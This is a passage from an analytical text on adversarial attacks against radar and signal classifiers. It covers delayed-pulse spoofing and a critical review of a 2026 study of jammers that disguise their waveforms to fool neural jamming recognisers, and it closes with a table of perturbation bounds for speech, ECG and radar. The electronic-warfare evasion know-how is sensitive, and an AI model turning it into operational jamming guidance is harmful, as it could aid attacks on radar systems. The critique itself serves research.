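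An attacker can change one point on the map with little power by sending back a delayed copy of the radar's pulse. Each microsecond of delay makes the false object appear 150 metres further away. The object can't appear nearer than the attacker unless the attacker can predict the next pulse.

A passive object, such as a metal reflector on a car, can return only the energy that reaches it. The natural bound is on the number, size and position of the reflectors. Controlling the phase of their echoes is nearly impossible for a car radar at 77 GHz, since moving a reflector by 1 millimetre changes the phase by about half a turn.

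### A jammer that disguises its signal

Some radars use a neural network to recognise the type of jamming they face, so that they can choose a countermeasure. In *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) study a jammer that alters its own waveform to make the radar choose the wrong countermeasure. Real recordings are secret, so they simulated ten types of jamming, with 2,000 complex samples per signal, and scaled the I and Q values to between −1 and 1. They limited the perturbation to an L∞ norm of 0.05.

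For a signal with a constant amplitude of 1, this limit permits a PSR of up to −23 dB. If the signal fills only a quarter of the window, the average PSR can reach −17 dB. Xing and colleagues justify the limit by saying that the quantisation noise of the transmitter's converter hides perturbations this small. That would require a very coarse converter, because even with 8 bits, a perturbation at the limit is about 27 dB stronger than the quantisation noise.

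Attacks designed on each of nine networks and tried on the other eight had an average success rate of 67%, compared with 57% for the best existing method. Attacks designed on recurrent networks succeeded least often against transformers, at 43%.

The method cuts the signal at random into three pieces and distorts each piece separately with a small delay and either noise or a phase rotation. It then averages the gradients over ten random draws. When the signal was left in one piece, as it would be in a simple channel, the success rate was 47%, close to the 44% of an ordinary attack without distortions. Most of the gain therefore comes from cutting up the signal. Cutting helps the perturbation transfer between networks, but this is weak evidence that the perturbation would survive propagation.

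Xing and colleagues also simulated phase changes and delays of up to 30 samples, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. However, they seem to have chosen the 256 test signals because the attack already worked on them. They did not simulate multiple echoes or the frequency spread caused by fast movement, and they plan to test on hardware in later work.

A jammer's false targets must still appear on the radar after the perturbation is added, much as a sender that hides its modulation must keep its bit error rate low. For one type of jamming, Xing and colleagues report that the perturbation left the strongest peak after the matched filter unchanged to three decimal places and raised the background by 5.8 dB. Even a weak perturbation should change the peak's height slightly, so the lack of any change may mean that they scaled each output to its own peak before comparing.

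They call the rise in background harmless because radars adjust their detection threshold to the surrounding noise, although they report no test with such a detector. The adjustment prevents extra false alarms but raises the threshold by up to 5.8 dB, which could hide weak targets. A background nearly four times as strong could also reveal the attack.

### Matching the bound to the receiver

| Signal | Receiver | Bound | What the bound misses |
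|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in a file | Software only | File format and automatic checks | People who listen later |
| Speech in a file | Software and a listener | Masking threshold, with any excess reported | Comparison with the original |
| Speech from a loudspeaker | Microphone and people in the room | Masking threshold, averaged over many rooms | Other listening positions, real loudspeakers |
| Stored ECG | Software only | Checks on the data's origin and values | Tampering before the device certifies the data |
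| Stored ECG | Software and a clinician | Smoothness, with amplitudes below diagnostic thresholds | Small changes that still alter the diagnosis, substituted recordings |
| Stored radar map or image | Software, perhaps an analyst | Pixel limit based on actual checks | Whether any wave could produce the change |
| Transmitted radar perturbation | Antenna, matched filter and network | Received power relative to the echo, plus the transmitter's peak limit | Visible changes in the background, lost false targets |
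| Reflectors on an object | Antenna, matched filter and network | Number, size and position of reflectors | Small movements that change the phase |
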